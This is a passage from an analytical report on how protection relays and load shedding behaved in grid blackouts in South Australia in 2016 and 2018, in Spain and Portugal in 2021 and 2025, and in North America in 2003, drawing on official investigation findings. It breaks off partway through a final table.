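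Heywood was carrying about 500 MW before the storm, and losing the wind farms would have raised the flow to about 950 MW. AEMO's steady-state study found that the link could most likely have carried 750 MW. By this rough calculation, the scheme would have needed to cut about 200 MW of demand, or find the same amount of power elsewhere, in the 0.7 seconds between the loss of the last wind farms and the opening of the link. By comparison, the blackout cut off 1,826 MW.

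Batteries suit this task because their power electronics can change output in a fraction of a second. A gas-fired generator first has to admit more fuel or steam, and the Torrens Island units near Adelaide could take up to six seconds to respond fully. A battery that is charging when the emergency begins helps more than an idle one, because it stops drawing power and then starts supplying it. The scheme built for Heywood uses batteries first and sheds load if they are not enough. In a shortfall like that of 2016, an idle 100 MW battery would have provided about half of the 200 MW.

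Setting the trigger is difficult. At about 15:40 on the day of the blackout, a drop in wind pushed the flow on Heywood to 585 MW, some 160 MW above its secure limit, and normal generator dispatch brought it back below the limit within 15 minutes. A scheme that reacted to that flow would have cut off customers unnecessarily.

### 25 August 2018: two separations in eight seconds

The 2018 event began more than a thousand kilometres from South Australia. At 13:11:39 lightning struck a tower holding both circuits of the link between Queensland and New South Wales, which was carrying 870 MW south. According to AEMO's *Final Report* (2019), relays disconnected only the faulty wire, or phase, of the three in each circuit. The remaining four wires could not carry the power stably, and the two states' grids began to lose synchronism.

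About a second later, the southern ends of the open phases reconnected automatically. The equipment at the Queensland end first checked whether the voltages on the two sides matched. They did not, so it kept the breakers open, and at 13:11:41.2 relays in New South Wales opened the whole link. The equipment worked as designed, but the design did not account for the same fault on both circuits. The line owners have since shortened the delay before reconnection and removed the check.

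Frequency now fell in the southern states. South Australia was exporting about 170 MW to Victoria, and its generators raised their output, as they should in a shortage, which pushed more power through Heywood. This set off a special protection scheme with a different purpose. The Emergency APD Portland Tripping scheme protects against the loss of the main lines between Heywood and the rest of Victoria, which would leave a large aluminium smelter at Portland connected only to South Australia. Since no single measurement identifies that situation reliably, the scheme looks for a combination:

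- the flow towards Heywood on the Victorian lines drops suddenly by more than 280 MW
- the flow from South Australia rises suddenly by more than 200 MW
- the frequency is below 49.7 Hz

All of this happened on 25 August with the Victorian lines intact. At 13:11:46.8, less than six seconds after Queensland separated, the scheme cut Heywood off from Victoria. AEMO found that the scheme had operated as designed but that its designers had not considered such an event. South Australian generators had been supporting the frequency in Victoria and New South Wales, and their response helped trigger the scheme, which ended that support.

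### What the batteries and the relays did

The eastern grid was now in three separate parts, and Tasmania, which exports power to Victoria over a direct-current cable, was also affected.

| Area | Extreme frequency | Automatic response | Load shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queensland | 50.9 Hz | Most large solar farms cut their output, largely after the peak | None |
| South Australia | 49.14 Hz, then 50.46 Hz | Battery supplied power, then absorbed it | None |
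| Victoria and New South Wales | 48.95 Hz | Under-frequency load shedding | 997 MW |
| Tasmania | Below 48.8 Hz | Cable exports rose by 130 MW, then contracted customers were cut off | 81 MW |

South Australia's large-scale battery storage was charging at 40 MW when the frequency began to fall. It could supply up to 100 MW, so it offset at most 140 MW of the shortage caused by the loss of Queensland. After the Heywood interconnector disconnected, the state had a surplus, and the battery switched back to charging. AEMO described both responses as valuable.

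Two aluminium smelters accounted for 904 MW of the load shed in Victoria and New South Wales, and the AER reported the same figures. The remaining 93 MW came from other customers, all in New South Wales. It is less certain what would have happened without load shedding. The two states had lost 1,040 MW of imports. The Tasmanian cable replaced about 130 MW, and they had 222 MW of fast reserves still available. If demand of about 11,800 MW falls by 2% for each hertz the frequency drops, supply and demand would have balanced only near 47.1 Hz, which is at the edge of what generators must tolerate. Some generators outside the reserve market probably also responded, so although the relays prevented a severe drop in frequency, the system might have avoided collapse without them.

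The Portland scheme made things worse for these two states by removing South Australia's support. It may not have been the only reason for the load shedding, because when the scheme acted, the frequency was already at 49.14 Hz and falling at about 0.12 Hz per second, so it was about a second away from the first threshold.

Shortly before disconnecting anyone, Tasmania's scheme uses the rate of change of frequency and other conditions to calculate how much load to shed, instead of shedding a fixed block, to avoid shedding too much. Its customers are industrial sites that have agreed to be cut off. After the scheme acted, the frequency overshot slightly, peaking at about 50.2 Hz.

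A similar disturbance ten years earlier had caused much less trouble. In February 2008 New South Wales lost 1,091 MW from Queensland, yet the frequency fell only to 49.55 Hz, no other state separated and no relay shed load. AEMO attributed most of the difference to generators that by 2018 no longer adjusted their output when the frequency changed, because neither the rules nor the market gave them a reason to. More than half of the fast reserves AEMO had bought for low frequency in 2018 were also in Queensland and South Australia, and could not help the other states once those two had separated.

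Slower controls also worked against the recovery, as they had in Europe in 2006. AEMO's central control system kept instructing generators in Queensland and South Australia to raise their output, and its dispatch software scheduled exports over links that were already disconnected. AEMO's new limits took effect for the 13:25 dispatch period, more than ten minutes after the separations. South Australia reconnected at 13:35 and Queensland at 14:20.

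### Better design or better luck

South Australia survived in 2018 mainly because the conditions were different. When the Heywood link opened in 2016, the state lost about half of its supply. In 2018 it was exporting when the link opened, so it was left with surplus power. Frequency rose at a peak rate of 0.65 Hz per second, about a ninth of the rate at which it had fallen in 2016, and generators reduced their output without anyone losing supply. The event could not test the scheme for saving the link, which responds to excessive imports, and the wind farms did not face a series of voltage dips.

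Synchronous generators were also producing more in 2018, 808 MW compared with 330 MW before the 2016 blackout. The new minimum may have contributed, but there was little wind that day. Wind farms with 1,811 MW of capacity were producing only 129 MW, so the gas-fired stations would probably have been running even without the rule. AEMO's *South Australia* (2018) worked out how much inertia the state needs when it runs as an island.

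The battery is the most likely to have made a difference. Judging by the Portland scheme's trigger levels, South Australia was exporting at least about 370 MW, roughly 23% of its generation, when the link opened. Queensland lost exports equal to only about 12% of its generation, yet its frequency rose further, to 50.9 Hz. The comparison is imperfect because AEMO had reserves ready for high frequency in South Australia and none in Queensland. Queensland also survived, which suggests that South Australia would probably have done so without a battery, though with a higher peak in frequency.

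Wrong and unknown settings turned up again in 2018. Four South Australian wind farms cut their output to zero because of an incorrect protection setting. This did no serious harm on a day with surplus power and little wind, but on a windy day with high imports it would have added to a shortage. About 30% of a monitored sample of rooftop solar systems installed in the state after October 2016 failed to reduce their output at high frequency as the Australian standard required. More than two years after the blackout exposed the same gap, AEMO recommended that owners report any setting that could disconnect a generator and was missing from AEMO's model.

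## Spain and Portugal 2021 and 2025: load shedding that worked and load shedding that failed

Only a few lines across the Pyrenees connect Spain and Portugal to the rest of the continental grid. Relays opened the alternating-current lines on 24 July 2021 and 28 April 2025. Both times the peninsula ran short of generation, its frequency fell, and under-frequency relays disconnected pumps and customers. In 2021 the frequency stopped falling at 48.68 Hz, and the peninsula rejoined the continental grid 33 minutes after the split. In 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all supply about five seconds after load shedding began. Load shedding failed because high voltage was making generators disconnect, and shedding load does not lower the voltage.

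### The fire at Moux

ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 24 July 2021* (2021), the operators' factual report, traced the 2021 split to a wildfire near Moux in southern France that burned close to two parallel 400-kilovolt circuits on the eastern route to Spain. The fire brigade knew about the lines and had an agreement with RTE, the French transmission operator, under which it could ask RTE to switch lines off, but in the rush nobody called. RTE therefore had no reason to plan for losing both circuits at once.

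At 16:33:12, when Spain was importing about 2,450 MW from France, the fire caused a short circuit and a relay opened the first circuit. RTE and its Spanish counterpart, REE, agreed at 16:34 to reduce the exchange from 2,500 to 1,200 MW, but the second circuit tripped at 16:35:24, before the reduction took effect. The power shifted to the remaining lines further west and overloaded them. The voltages in Spain and France were now out of step by almost a quarter of a cycle, close to the limit that South Australia had passed in 2016.

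The grid stayed stable like this for more than a minute. Then a relay opened the Argia–Cantegrit line in south-western France because its overload had lasted 60 seconds. ENTSO-E's investigators called this the point of no return. Spain lost synchronism with France, and within 4.3 seconds relays had opened the remaining cross-border lines. RTE and REE had installed loss-of-synchronism relays at both ends of these lines so that any split would happen there. Under-frequency protection in Morocco also opened the link across the Strait of Gibraltar, as it had in 2006.

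All the line relays followed their settings. The overload relay still split the strained grid, because it was set to trip after one minute and the operators' remedy needed more than two and a half minutes.

### What stopped the fall in 2021

Frequency near the centre of the peninsula fell at 0.5 to 0.6 Hz per second. With the 35.4 GW load and 4-second inertia constant from ENTSO-E's model, the formula for the initial rate of fall gives 0.43 Hz per second for the loss of 2,450 MW of imports. The faster recorded fall suggests that generators had already begun to disconnect.

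Relays then disconnected load in this order:

| Threshold | What the relays disconnected | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 49.8 Hz | Pumps in Portugal | 185 MW |
| 49.5 Hz | Pumps in Spain | 1,004 MW |
| 49.3 Hz | Pumps in Spain and Portugal | 1,113 MW |
| 49.2 Hz | Portuguese industrial customers with interruptible contracts | 394 MW |
| 49.0 Hz | Customers in Spain, Portugal and a corner of France | 2,063 MW |
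| 48.8 Hz | Customers in Portugal | 256 MW |
| 48.7 Hz | Customers in Spain | 1,987 MW |

The corner of France was an area in the eastern Pyrenees that stayed connected to Spain after the split. The itemised amounts add up to 7,002 MW, including 2,302 MW of pumps. The remaining 4,700 MW is about 170 MW less than ENTSO-E's overall total of 4,872 MW for load other than pumps.

Spain's first two steps should each have shed 10% of load, but they shed 5.2% and 6.6%. The frequency fell only slightly below the second step's threshold, for about half a second, so some of that step's relays may not have operated. That cannot explain the shortfall in the first step, because the frequency fell 0.3 Hz below its threshold. Solar power was producing about a third of Spain's electricity at the time, and the relays probably disconnected some of it along with the load. Portugal's two steps shed 13.2% of load,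 almost exactly as planned, although one large pump there failed to trip.

Generators totalling 3,764 MW disconnected during the event, about 1.5 times the lost imports. In Spain, all but one gas-fired unit were embedded. ACER, the European energy regulators' agency, summarised the later inquiry in *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022). The inquiry found that the defence plans had functioned properly, and the tripping of embedded generators was one of its main concerns.

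The calculation used for 2006 shows how much depended on those generators. Imports and generation together fell by about 6,200 MW. Without cutting off customers, using the 430 MW of reserves and disconnecting the pumps would have left a gap of about 3,500 MW. By the 2% rule, the frequency would have had to fall to about 45 Hz to close that gap, and the large power stations would have disconnected long before then. If only half of the embedded generators had tripped while the frequency was falling, the frequency would have settled near 47.7 Hz, barely above the limit. Load shedding therefore very probably prevented a blackout. But if no generators had tripped, the pumps and reserves alone could have covered the lost imports, and few customers, if any, would have had to be cut off.

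### High voltage after the 2021 split

While the western lines were overloaded, the voltage near the border fell. Spain responded correctly by disconnecting twelve shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power and so hold the voltage down. Operators switched off ten, and automatic controls switched off two.

Disconnecting the shunt reactors had helped before the split but was harmful afterwards. About a minute after the split, the voltage at Hernani, near the French border, reached 451.2 kV on a grid with a nominal voltage of 400 kV. ENTSO-E attributed the rise to the disconnected reactors, the loss of the cross-border lines and the shedding of thousands of megawatts of load by relays.

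The voltage peaked after the frequency had stopped falling, and no further collapse followed. At 16:55, once frequency and voltage were stable, operators in Spain began reconnecting customers in steps of no more than 200 MW. At 17:09 they rejoined the two grids through the line between Hernani and Argia. Their frequencies still differed by 0.22 Hz, and for about half a minute power swung back and forth across the border by as much as 1,840 MW.

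### Rising voltage on 28 April 2025

ENTSO-E also assembled the panel that investigated the 2025 blackout. Its 49 members came from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators. Engineers from the unaffected Austrian and Hungarian operators led it. The panel called the event the first overvoltage blackout on the European grid in its presentation of findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (ENTSO-E, 2026). It left liability, which Spanish companies and REE still dispute, to the national authorities.

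The morning was sunny, and Spain was exporting up to 5 GW. From 12:03, and again from 12:19, power and voltage oscillated for several minutes across the peninsula and beyond. Operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports to France, changing the operating mode of the direct-current link and, according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), switching in 11 transmission lines in Spain. These measures also raised the voltage, because there were now more lines carrying less power, and they produced more reactive power.

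At 12:32 the voltage was still below 420 kV, within the operating limits, but the grid had few ways of holding it there. Spain's rules allowed its 400 kV network to run as high as 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. The Spanish limit left little room below the level at which power plants disconnect themselves.

Most Spanish wind and solar plants also ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in the same proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. If such a plant is absorbing reactive power and cuts its output by half, it absorbs half as much, even if the voltage is already too high. Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, the large plants of this kind reduced their output by about 500 MW. In *The Iberian Blackout*, which they revised after the panel reported, Albustami and Taha (2025) calculated that at a typical power factor of 0.98 this would have reduced the reactive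 power absorbed by about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr).

Conventional power stations were required to adjust their reactive power to the voltage in at least 75% of samples, but the rules set no response time. Several stations fell short of the 75% that morning.

Operators switched the shunt reactors by hand. They had disconnected some during the oscillations, when the voltage dipped, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in service.

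### From the first trip to the blackout

The trade magazine Modern Power Systems set out the timing from the panel's earlier factual report, and the final report kept the three main losses of generation:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Wind and solar plants on distribution networks lose 208 MW; those networks draw about 317 MW more |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer trips near Granada; 355 MW lost |
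| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip; 727 MW lost |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants trip in five provinces; 928 MW lost |
| 12:33:19 | The peninsula begins to lose synchronism; load shedding starts |
| 12:33:20.5 | The link to Morocco opens |
| 12:33:21.5 | The alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24.0 | The direct-current link to France trips, and the whole system collapses |

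The Granada trip shows how voltage can be acceptable on one side of a transformer and too high on the other. The relay was on the 220-kilovolt side of the transformer that connected several plants to the grid, and the voltage on the 400-kilovolt side was only 417.9 kV. At the nominal ratio of 400 to 220, the relay's side would have been at about 230 kV, 4% above normal. But engineers can change a transformer's ratio by moving its taps. If the taps had been set to turn 400 kV into 232 kV, which would suit a period of low voltage, the relay's side would have been at 242 kV, 10% above normal. Albustami and Taha noted that automatic tap changers typically wait 30 to 120 seconds before each step, so they cannot correct such a mismatch during a fast rise.

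The plants behind the transformer had been producing 355 MW and absorbing 165 MVAr, and the trip removed both. The Badajoz plants disconnected 19 seconds later. The recorded voltage there was 435.4 kV, although the loss of the plants may already have affected that reading.

Some relays disconnected plants that the European rules required to stay connected. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, at least ten trips did not comply with the rules. Some relays acted instantly, or measured the voltage at a point away from the plant's connection to the grid. ENTSO-E's panel found that many protection settings either broke the requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid. South Australia's wind farms had revealed the same kind of problem in 2016, except that the hidden limit there was on repeated low voltages.

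Small solar installations disconnected as well. Distribution companies had no live measurements from units below 1 MW, and the panel estimated the loss partly from one inverter manufacturer's data. These disconnections could explain why distribution networks began to draw more power in the minute before the Granada trip, but a real increase in demand could also explain some of the change. With less rooftop power and slightly higher demand, more of the solar farms' output was probably used nearby. The panel found that some transmission lines therefore carried less power, which raised the voltage again.

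The exact sequence of events remains uncertain. *Final Report released* (2026), on the Australian electricity-market site WattClarity, quoted the panel's warning that its timeline may omit some trips. Several plant owners had no fault recordings and could not explain why their plants had disconnected.

### How an overvoltage cascade feeds itself

Most of the blackouts described so far spread through overloaded lines or falling frequency. In Spain the process ran through reactive power:

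1. A plant that is absorbing reactive power disconnects. The reactive power it was absorbing stays on the grid, and the voltage rises nearby.
2. The higher voltage reaches the relay settings of other plants. They disconnect and stop absorbing reactive power too.
3. The lines that carried the plants' output are now lighter, so they produce more reactive power, and the voltage rises further.
4. The peninsula has lost generation, so power flows in from France to replace it. If the loss is large enough, the generators on the two sides fall out of step and relays open the border lines.
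5. The frequency falls, and relays disconnect pumps and customers.
6. Shedding that load makes the lines lighter still and removes motors and transformers that were absorbing reactive power. If the voltage is already too high, it can rise again and disconnect more generators, and the frequency keeps falling.

Albustami and Taha expressed the link between one trip and the next as a comparison. Leaving out the transformer ratio, the next plant's relay picks up if

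reactive absorption lost × local sensitivity of voltage ≥ relay threshold − present voltage.

Suppose, for illustration, that the voltage near a solar farm rises by 0.05 kV for every MVAr of absorption lost, and that the farm's relay trips it at 440 kV. A loss of 165 MVAr, as at Granada, raises the voltage by about 8 kV. If the voltage was 418 kV beforehand, it reaches 426 kV and the farm stays connected, but if it was 435 kV, the highest level Spain allowed, it reaches 443 kV and the farm trips. The farm's own absorption is then lost too, so the next plant is exposed to the combined rise.

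*Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) pointed out that the abnormal voltages of 28 April remained largely within Spain and Portugal, while the frequency disturbance spread across the whole continental grid. The cascade became a national blackout because high voltage disconnected generators, and the loss of generation then separated the peninsula from the neighbours that could have supplied it.

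### What load shedding did in 2025

Under-frequency relays began operating at about 12:33:19. The panel concluded that both countries' defence plans activated but could not stop the blackout because it was an overvoltage event. According to Albustami and Taha's summary of the final report, load shedding operated correctly at the transmission level, while overvoltages were widespread before and during the shedding.

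Load shedding in 2025 did not fail for the reasons it failed in India or South Australia. Carbon Brief, a climate and energy news site, reported that the frequency fell to 48 Hz, the threshold for the last compulsory step in continental Europe, so it was low enough to trigger all the steps. If the fall took the three seconds during which the plans were activating, the frequency dropped by about 0.7 Hz per second on average, close to the rate in 2021, when the relays had enough time to act.

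It is not clear from the records how much load the relays removed. According to the final report, distribution companies had few high-speed recordings. The report also mentioned reverse-power blocking, which stops a relay from disconnecting a feeder that is sending power to the grid. This avoids cutting off useful generation, but on a sunny day it can leave the relays with less load to shed.

The direct-current link briefly worsened the peninsula's power shortage. It kept exporting to France for about 2.4 seconds after the alternating-current lines had opened and left the peninsula on its own.

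The evidence that load shedding can raise voltage is stronger than the evidence that it did much harm on 28 April. Operators recorded 451 kV on the same grid in 2021, although load shedding was only one of the causes. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American electricity research institute EPRI, also says that load shedding may be less effective where voltage control is impaired and can sometimes make overvoltage worse. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish power companies with an interest in who is blamed, paid for that review. For 2025, the panel listed a further loss of reactive absorption by load and generators among the contributing factors, but high voltage can also cause customers' equipment to disconnect without any load shedding.

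Simulations show that the mechanism is possible. Albustami and Taha reproduced it on a 2,000-node test network with wind and solar plants that had overvoltage relays. Their method treats load shedding as a disturbance, rather than a remedy, because it may push a plant's voltage past its relay setting. In their tests, the method identified every event that led to another trip within the relays' operating time. But the network was not a model of Spain's, and a simulation built to include the feedback cannot show how much of the actual voltage rise came from load shedding.

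The peninsula would almost certainly have collapsed even without load shedding. More than 2.5 GW of generation had tripped before the frequency reached the first threshold, the voltage was still rising sharply, and Spain was already losing synchronism. By the standard set out at the beginning, load shedding failed to rescue the grid. It may also have hastened the collapse, but by no more than a few seconds.

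UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quoted the panel's finding that the peninsula would have lost synchronism even with significantly higher inertia. The generators were disconnecting because of voltage, not frequency.

| | 24 July 2021 | 28 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial cause | Fire tripped two lines in France | Rising voltage tripped generators in Spain |
| Spain's exchange with France | Importing about 2,450 MW | Exporting |
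| Voltage as the frequency began to fall | Low near the French border | Above 435 kV in parts of Spain |
| Average rate of fall | 0.5–0.6 Hz per second | Roughly 0.7 Hz per second |
| Lowest frequency | 48.68 Hz | 48 Hz or below, then collapse |
| Load and pumps shed | About 7,000 MW | Not established |
| Result | Reconnected after 33 minutes | 31,500 MW of load lost |
| Time to restore supply | Reconnection of customers began after 19 minutes | About 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain |

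The difference in voltage probably matters most. In 2021 the voltage near the border was low when the relays started shedding load, so a rise in voltage did no harm at first. In 2025 the voltage was already too high when shedding began.

### Defence plans that respond to voltage

The panel recommended modernising the defence plans to account for fast voltage changes. The compulsory part of a European plan currently responds to frequency. On 28 April, it therefore shed load only after high voltage had disconnected more than 2.5 GW of generation, and shedding load could raise the voltage further.

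The panel concluded that manual switching was too slow in the last 38 seconds and that only automatic voltage control could have limited the voltage rise. Such control would have to absorb reactive power. Generators, direct-current links and STATCOMs (power-electronic devices that supply or absorb reactive power within about a tenth of a second) can do this. On smaller test networks, Albustami and Taha found that quick actions of this kind prevented further trips whenever their method had judged them feasible.

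Automatic switching of shunt reactors would be a simpler step. EPRI described such schemes as effective but little used in Spain, where 42% of the reactor capacity was idle when the voltage began its final rise. The 19 seconds between the trips at Granada and Badajoz would have been long enough for a relay to connect some of it. But a relay set to Spain's 435 kV limit would not yet have acted when the plants at Granada tripped, because the 400 kV side there was at 417.9 kV. A lower trigger, or one based on how fast the voltage is rising, would act sooner but might also respond to an oscillation and connect reactors just before the voltage dipped.

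Blocking load shedding when the voltage is high would let the frequency keep falling. When the voltage is high and the frequency is low, a plan has to remove load and absorb reactive power at the same time. Disconnecting the feeders whose loss raises the voltage least would also help, but choosing them requires measurements of reactive as well as active power.

Other recommendations, among the 21 that Digital Substation counted, aim to stop the cascade before a defence plan has to act. They include having wind and solar plants control voltage instead of keeping a fixed power factor, running 400-kilovolt networks between 380 and 420 kV throughout Europe, checking protection settings, and introducing ride-through requirements for units below 1 MW. According to UKERC, REE had already identified the lack of voltage control by renewable plants before the blackout and was waiting for the regulator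 to approve a change.

The rules for classifying incidents are also designed for slower events. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026), a post on the legal blog gruizlegal, reproduces part of the final report. Voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, but the European incident scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. The event was rated at the top of the scale because of the blackout, not the overvoltage that caused it.

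In April 2026, Balkan Green Energy News reported that another ENTSO-E panel had found that overvoltage caused a blackout in North Macedonia, as it had in Spain and Portugal in 2025.

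## North America 2003: relays that spread the blackout

On 14 August 2003, voltage in northern Ohio was low and the lines were heavily loaded. Some relays responded to that combination as if it were a short circuit and disconnected their lines. Seven minutes after the most important of these trips, power was out across an area of the northeastern United States and Ontario with about 50 million people. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the relays did not cause the blackout but "greatly expanded and accelerated" its spread.

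### How a distance relay locates a fault

A distance relay measures the voltage and current at one end of a line and divides the voltage by the current to get the apparent impedance, in ohms. During a short circuit, this impedance depends mainly on the length of wire between the relay and the fault. If a line has an impedance of 0.4 ohms per kilometre, a reading of 10 ohms means the fault is 25 km away.

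The relay has three zones. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and trips without delay. It stops short of the far end because the relay cannot reliably distinguish a fault at the end of its own line from one just beyond it. Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little more, and trips after a slight delay. Zone 3 reaches well beyond the line and trips after one to two seconds. It is a backup in case a relay or breaker on neighbouring equipment fails to clear a fault there.

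Ordinary load also produces a reading, normally far above any zone's limit, but the reading falls as the current rises and falls further if the voltage drops. Suppose a 345-kilovolt line is 100 km long and has an impedance of 40 ohms. Its relay trips below 32 ohms in zone 1, 50 ohms in zone 2 and 80 ohms in zone 3. The voltage between each wire and the ground is normally about 200 kilovolts.

| Condition | Voltage | Current | Reading | Response |
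|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load | 200 kV | 1,000 A | 200 ohms | None |
| Short circuit 25 km away | 80 kV | 8,000 A | 10 ohms | Opens at once (zone 1) |
| Heavy load, normal voltage | 200 kV | 2,160 A | 93 ohms | None |
| Same power, voltage 10% low | 180 kV | 2,400 A | 75 ohms | Opens after one to two seconds (zone 3) |

The line delivers the same power in the last two rows. At the lower voltage it carries 11% more current, so the reading falls by 19%, which brings it into zone 3. The relay then opens a healthy line as if there were a fault 188 km away.

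Real relays also use the angle between voltage and current to help tell a short circuit, which draws mostly reactive power, from ordinary load, which draws mostly active power. The two are harder to tell apart when a line carries a lot of reactive power, as lines into an area with low voltage often do.

### The Sammis–Star trip

By 15:41 on 14 August, untrimmed trees had put three 345-kilovolt lines around Cleveland and Akron out of service, and operators at the local utility, FirstEnergy, didn't know because their alarms had failed. The power shifted to the 138-kilovolt network, where lines also began to overheat, sag and short-circuit. One of them, Dale–West Canton, carried 160 to 180% of its normal rating until it tripped at 16:05:55.

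When another line tripped, much of its power moved to the 345-kilovolt line from the Sammis power station to the Star substation. Two seconds later a zone 3 relay at Sammis opened that line, although there was no short circuit. NERC's *Technical Analysis of the August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) put the flow at 130% of the line's emergency rating. The reactive power on the line was almost ten times higher than earlier in the day. The relay worked as designed. Engineers had given it a long reach so that it would respond to a fault on the far side of a transformer at Star if a breaker there failed.

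Substation equipment, not the wires, set this line's rating, so sagging was not a danger. Opening the line protected that equipment at most, and it cut the last 345-kilovolt route from southeastern to northern Ohio.

### From Ohio to New York

The grid settled again after the Sammis–Star trip, and for three minutes power flows were fairly steady. The Task Force then recorded this sequence:

| Time | Lines that opened | Effect |
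|---|---|---|
| 16:08:59 | Galion–Ohio Central–Muskingum | Another route into northern Ohio is lost |
| 16:09:06 | East Lima–Fostoria Central, with voltage at 80% | Flow from Michigan into northern Ohio jumps from 200 to 2,300 MW |
| 16:10:36–16:10:37 | Argenta–Battle Creek, Argenta–Tompkins, Battle Creek–Oneida | Routes to Detroit from the west are lost |
| 16:10:38.2–16:10:38.4 | Hampton–Pontiac, Thetford–Jewell | Detroit loses its remaining links to western and northern Michigan |
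| 16:10:38.6 | Perry–Ashtabula | Northern Ohio loses its link to Pennsylvania |
| 16:10:45 | Last main lines from New Jersey and across northern Ontario | The northeast separates from the rest of the eastern grid |

Three minutes passed between the Sammis–Star trip and the next one in the table, but later six lines opened within 2.4 seconds. After the last of them, Perry–Ashtabula, opened, power could reach Detroit, Cleveland and Toledo only through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario, entering Michigan from the east. The flow from Ontario peaked at 3,700 MW, then reversed within about a second. Generators lost synchronism, and by 16:13 more than 508 generating units had shut down.

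Between 16:06:01 and 16:10:38.6, backup zones opened thirteen important 345 and 138 kilovolt lines, in addition to Sammis–Star. The count includes some doubtful cases, such as the Galion line, where the first and last trips were responses to ground faults, with a zone 3 trip in between.

Several relays in Michigan were nominally zone 2 relays, but their owner had set them to reach more than 200% beyond the line without the deliberate delay of a normal zone 3 relay. The Task Force wrote that the backup relays tripped after their lines became overloaded, but its own simulation showed that the routes into Detroit from the west and north were not overloaded before the relays disconnected them.

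### What slower relays would have allowed

The Task Force estimated that if the backup zones had not opened the lines, they might have stayed in service for another 20 to 30 minutes, until the wires sagged into something. Dale–West Canton had lasted about 20 minutes while severely overloaded. The grid did not become unstable until at least 16:10:38, and the investigators thought the period of slow deterioration could have lasted from 15 minutes to an hour. Their model closely matched the recordings up to 16:10:40, so this part of their analysis is more reliable than their account of the seconds that followed.

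It is less certain that operators would have used the extra time. FirstEnergy's staff began to realise at about 15:45 that their grid was in trouble, but they never declared an emergency. The company could disconnect few customers remotely. Its neighbour AEP recognised the overloads but found no practical way to relieve them across company boundaries. An extra 15 minutes would probably not have been enough for these operators to prevent a blackout in northern Ohio, although an hour might have been.

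The backup trips still made the blackout worse by the standard used for the other blackouts, because they brought on the collapse sooner. They probably also made it larger. In Michigan, they cut off Detroit before most operators outside Ohio had any reason to act.

### The 1,500 megawatts that nobody disconnected

Disconnecting 1,500 MW of customers in the Cleveland–Akron area before 16:05:57 would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service, according to the Task Force's simulation. The line's load would have fallen from 120% to 101% of its rating, and the voltage at Star would have risen from 90.8% to 95.9% of normal. The investigators concluded that this could have averted the blackout. The 1,500 MW is about 2.4% of the 61,800 MW load in the area the blackout eventually affected.

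FirstEnergy had no under-voltage load shedding there, and its operators did not shed load by hand. Its under-frequency relays could not help with an overloaded line because the frequency across the eastern grid was close to normal, and the Sammis–Star trip raised it slightly. Those relays acted only after northern Ohio had begun to break away, cutting off about 1,750 MW around Cleveland between 16:10:39 and 16:10:50. That was more than the investigators' figure but almost five minutes too late.

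It is less clear that an automatic scheme would have saved the line. Under-voltage relays typically shed load several seconds after the voltage falls to between 89 and 92% of normal, or somewhat higher. The 90.8% at Star corresponds to a line loading of 120%, which the line exceeded only after Dale–West Canton tripped, two seconds before the line itself did. If that is right, a scheme with a typical threshold and delay would have acted too late. A higher threshold would have allowed more time but made unnecessary load shedding more likely on other hot afternoons.

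Manual load shedding could have worked at any time in the 24 minutes after the third 345-kilovolt line was lost for good at 15:41, if operators had known the state of the grid. The amount of load they needed to shed grew quickly as more lines failed, so they could have shed less by acting early.

An under-voltage scheme might also have limited the damage after the Sammis–Star trip. The investigators' model indicated that such relays might have operated by 16:09:06, when the voltage on the East Lima line had fallen to 80%, and shed enough load to reduce or remove the later overloads. This is hard to reconcile with a statement elsewhere in the same report that the chance to stop the cascade by shedding load ended with Sammis–Star. NERC said more precisely that only automatic protection could have mitigated the cascade after that trip.

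### What the line trips protected

Relays also kept the blackout from spreading further. When the surge towards Michigan rebounded, zone 1 relays opened two 345-kilovolt lines between Pennsylvania and New York at 16:10:39. Zone 1 covered 80% of each line's length. Because the lines were 285 and 333 km long, the relays would trip on a wide range of readings, including those the power swing produced. As in Ohio, the relays responded to current that was not caused by a fault, but this time the trips helped separate the failing area from the rest of the grid.

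The larger part of the eastern grid, to the south and west, was left with about 3,700 MW of excess generation, but its frequency rose only to 60.3 Hz and it was not seriously affected. In northwestern Ontario, zone 1 relays opened a 168 km line and left that region connected to Manitoba and Minnesota, which kept their supply.

The relays helped stop the spread, but the swings also weakened with distance, and the dense high-voltage networks in Pennsylvania and further west absorbed much of them. The Task Force examined whether a special protection scheme could have deliberately separated the regions earlier. It found no event or measurement that could have triggered one in time, and it warned that separating the regions might itself have set off damaging swings.

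Backup protection was also useful during the slow phase in Ohio. At 15:45 a 138-kilovolt breaker at the Canton Central substation failed to clear a fault. A local relay that monitors for such failures opened the neighbouring breakers and cleared it, although two large transformers stayed disconnected. Without backup protection, cases like this would lead to fires and damaged equipment. But at 15:59 a similar relay at West Akron opened five lines when there was no fault. A breaker there had received a signal to open because the power flow through a transformer had reversed, and the relay acted because the breaker was slow to operate.

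NERC reported that most customers had power back within hours, but that parts of the United States waited two days. The Task Force put that wait at four days. Undamaged lines and generators must have made the recovery faster, but this is a weaker defense of the relays that shut generators down before they were in danger. Some generators had under-voltage relays that tripped at 90% of normal voltage or above, although the investigators saw no need for a setting above 80%.

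### Where load shedding saved an island

After the northeast had separated, it broke into smaller parts, and under-frequency relays disconnected roughly 25,000 MW of customers.

| Area | Load shed by under-frequency relays | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
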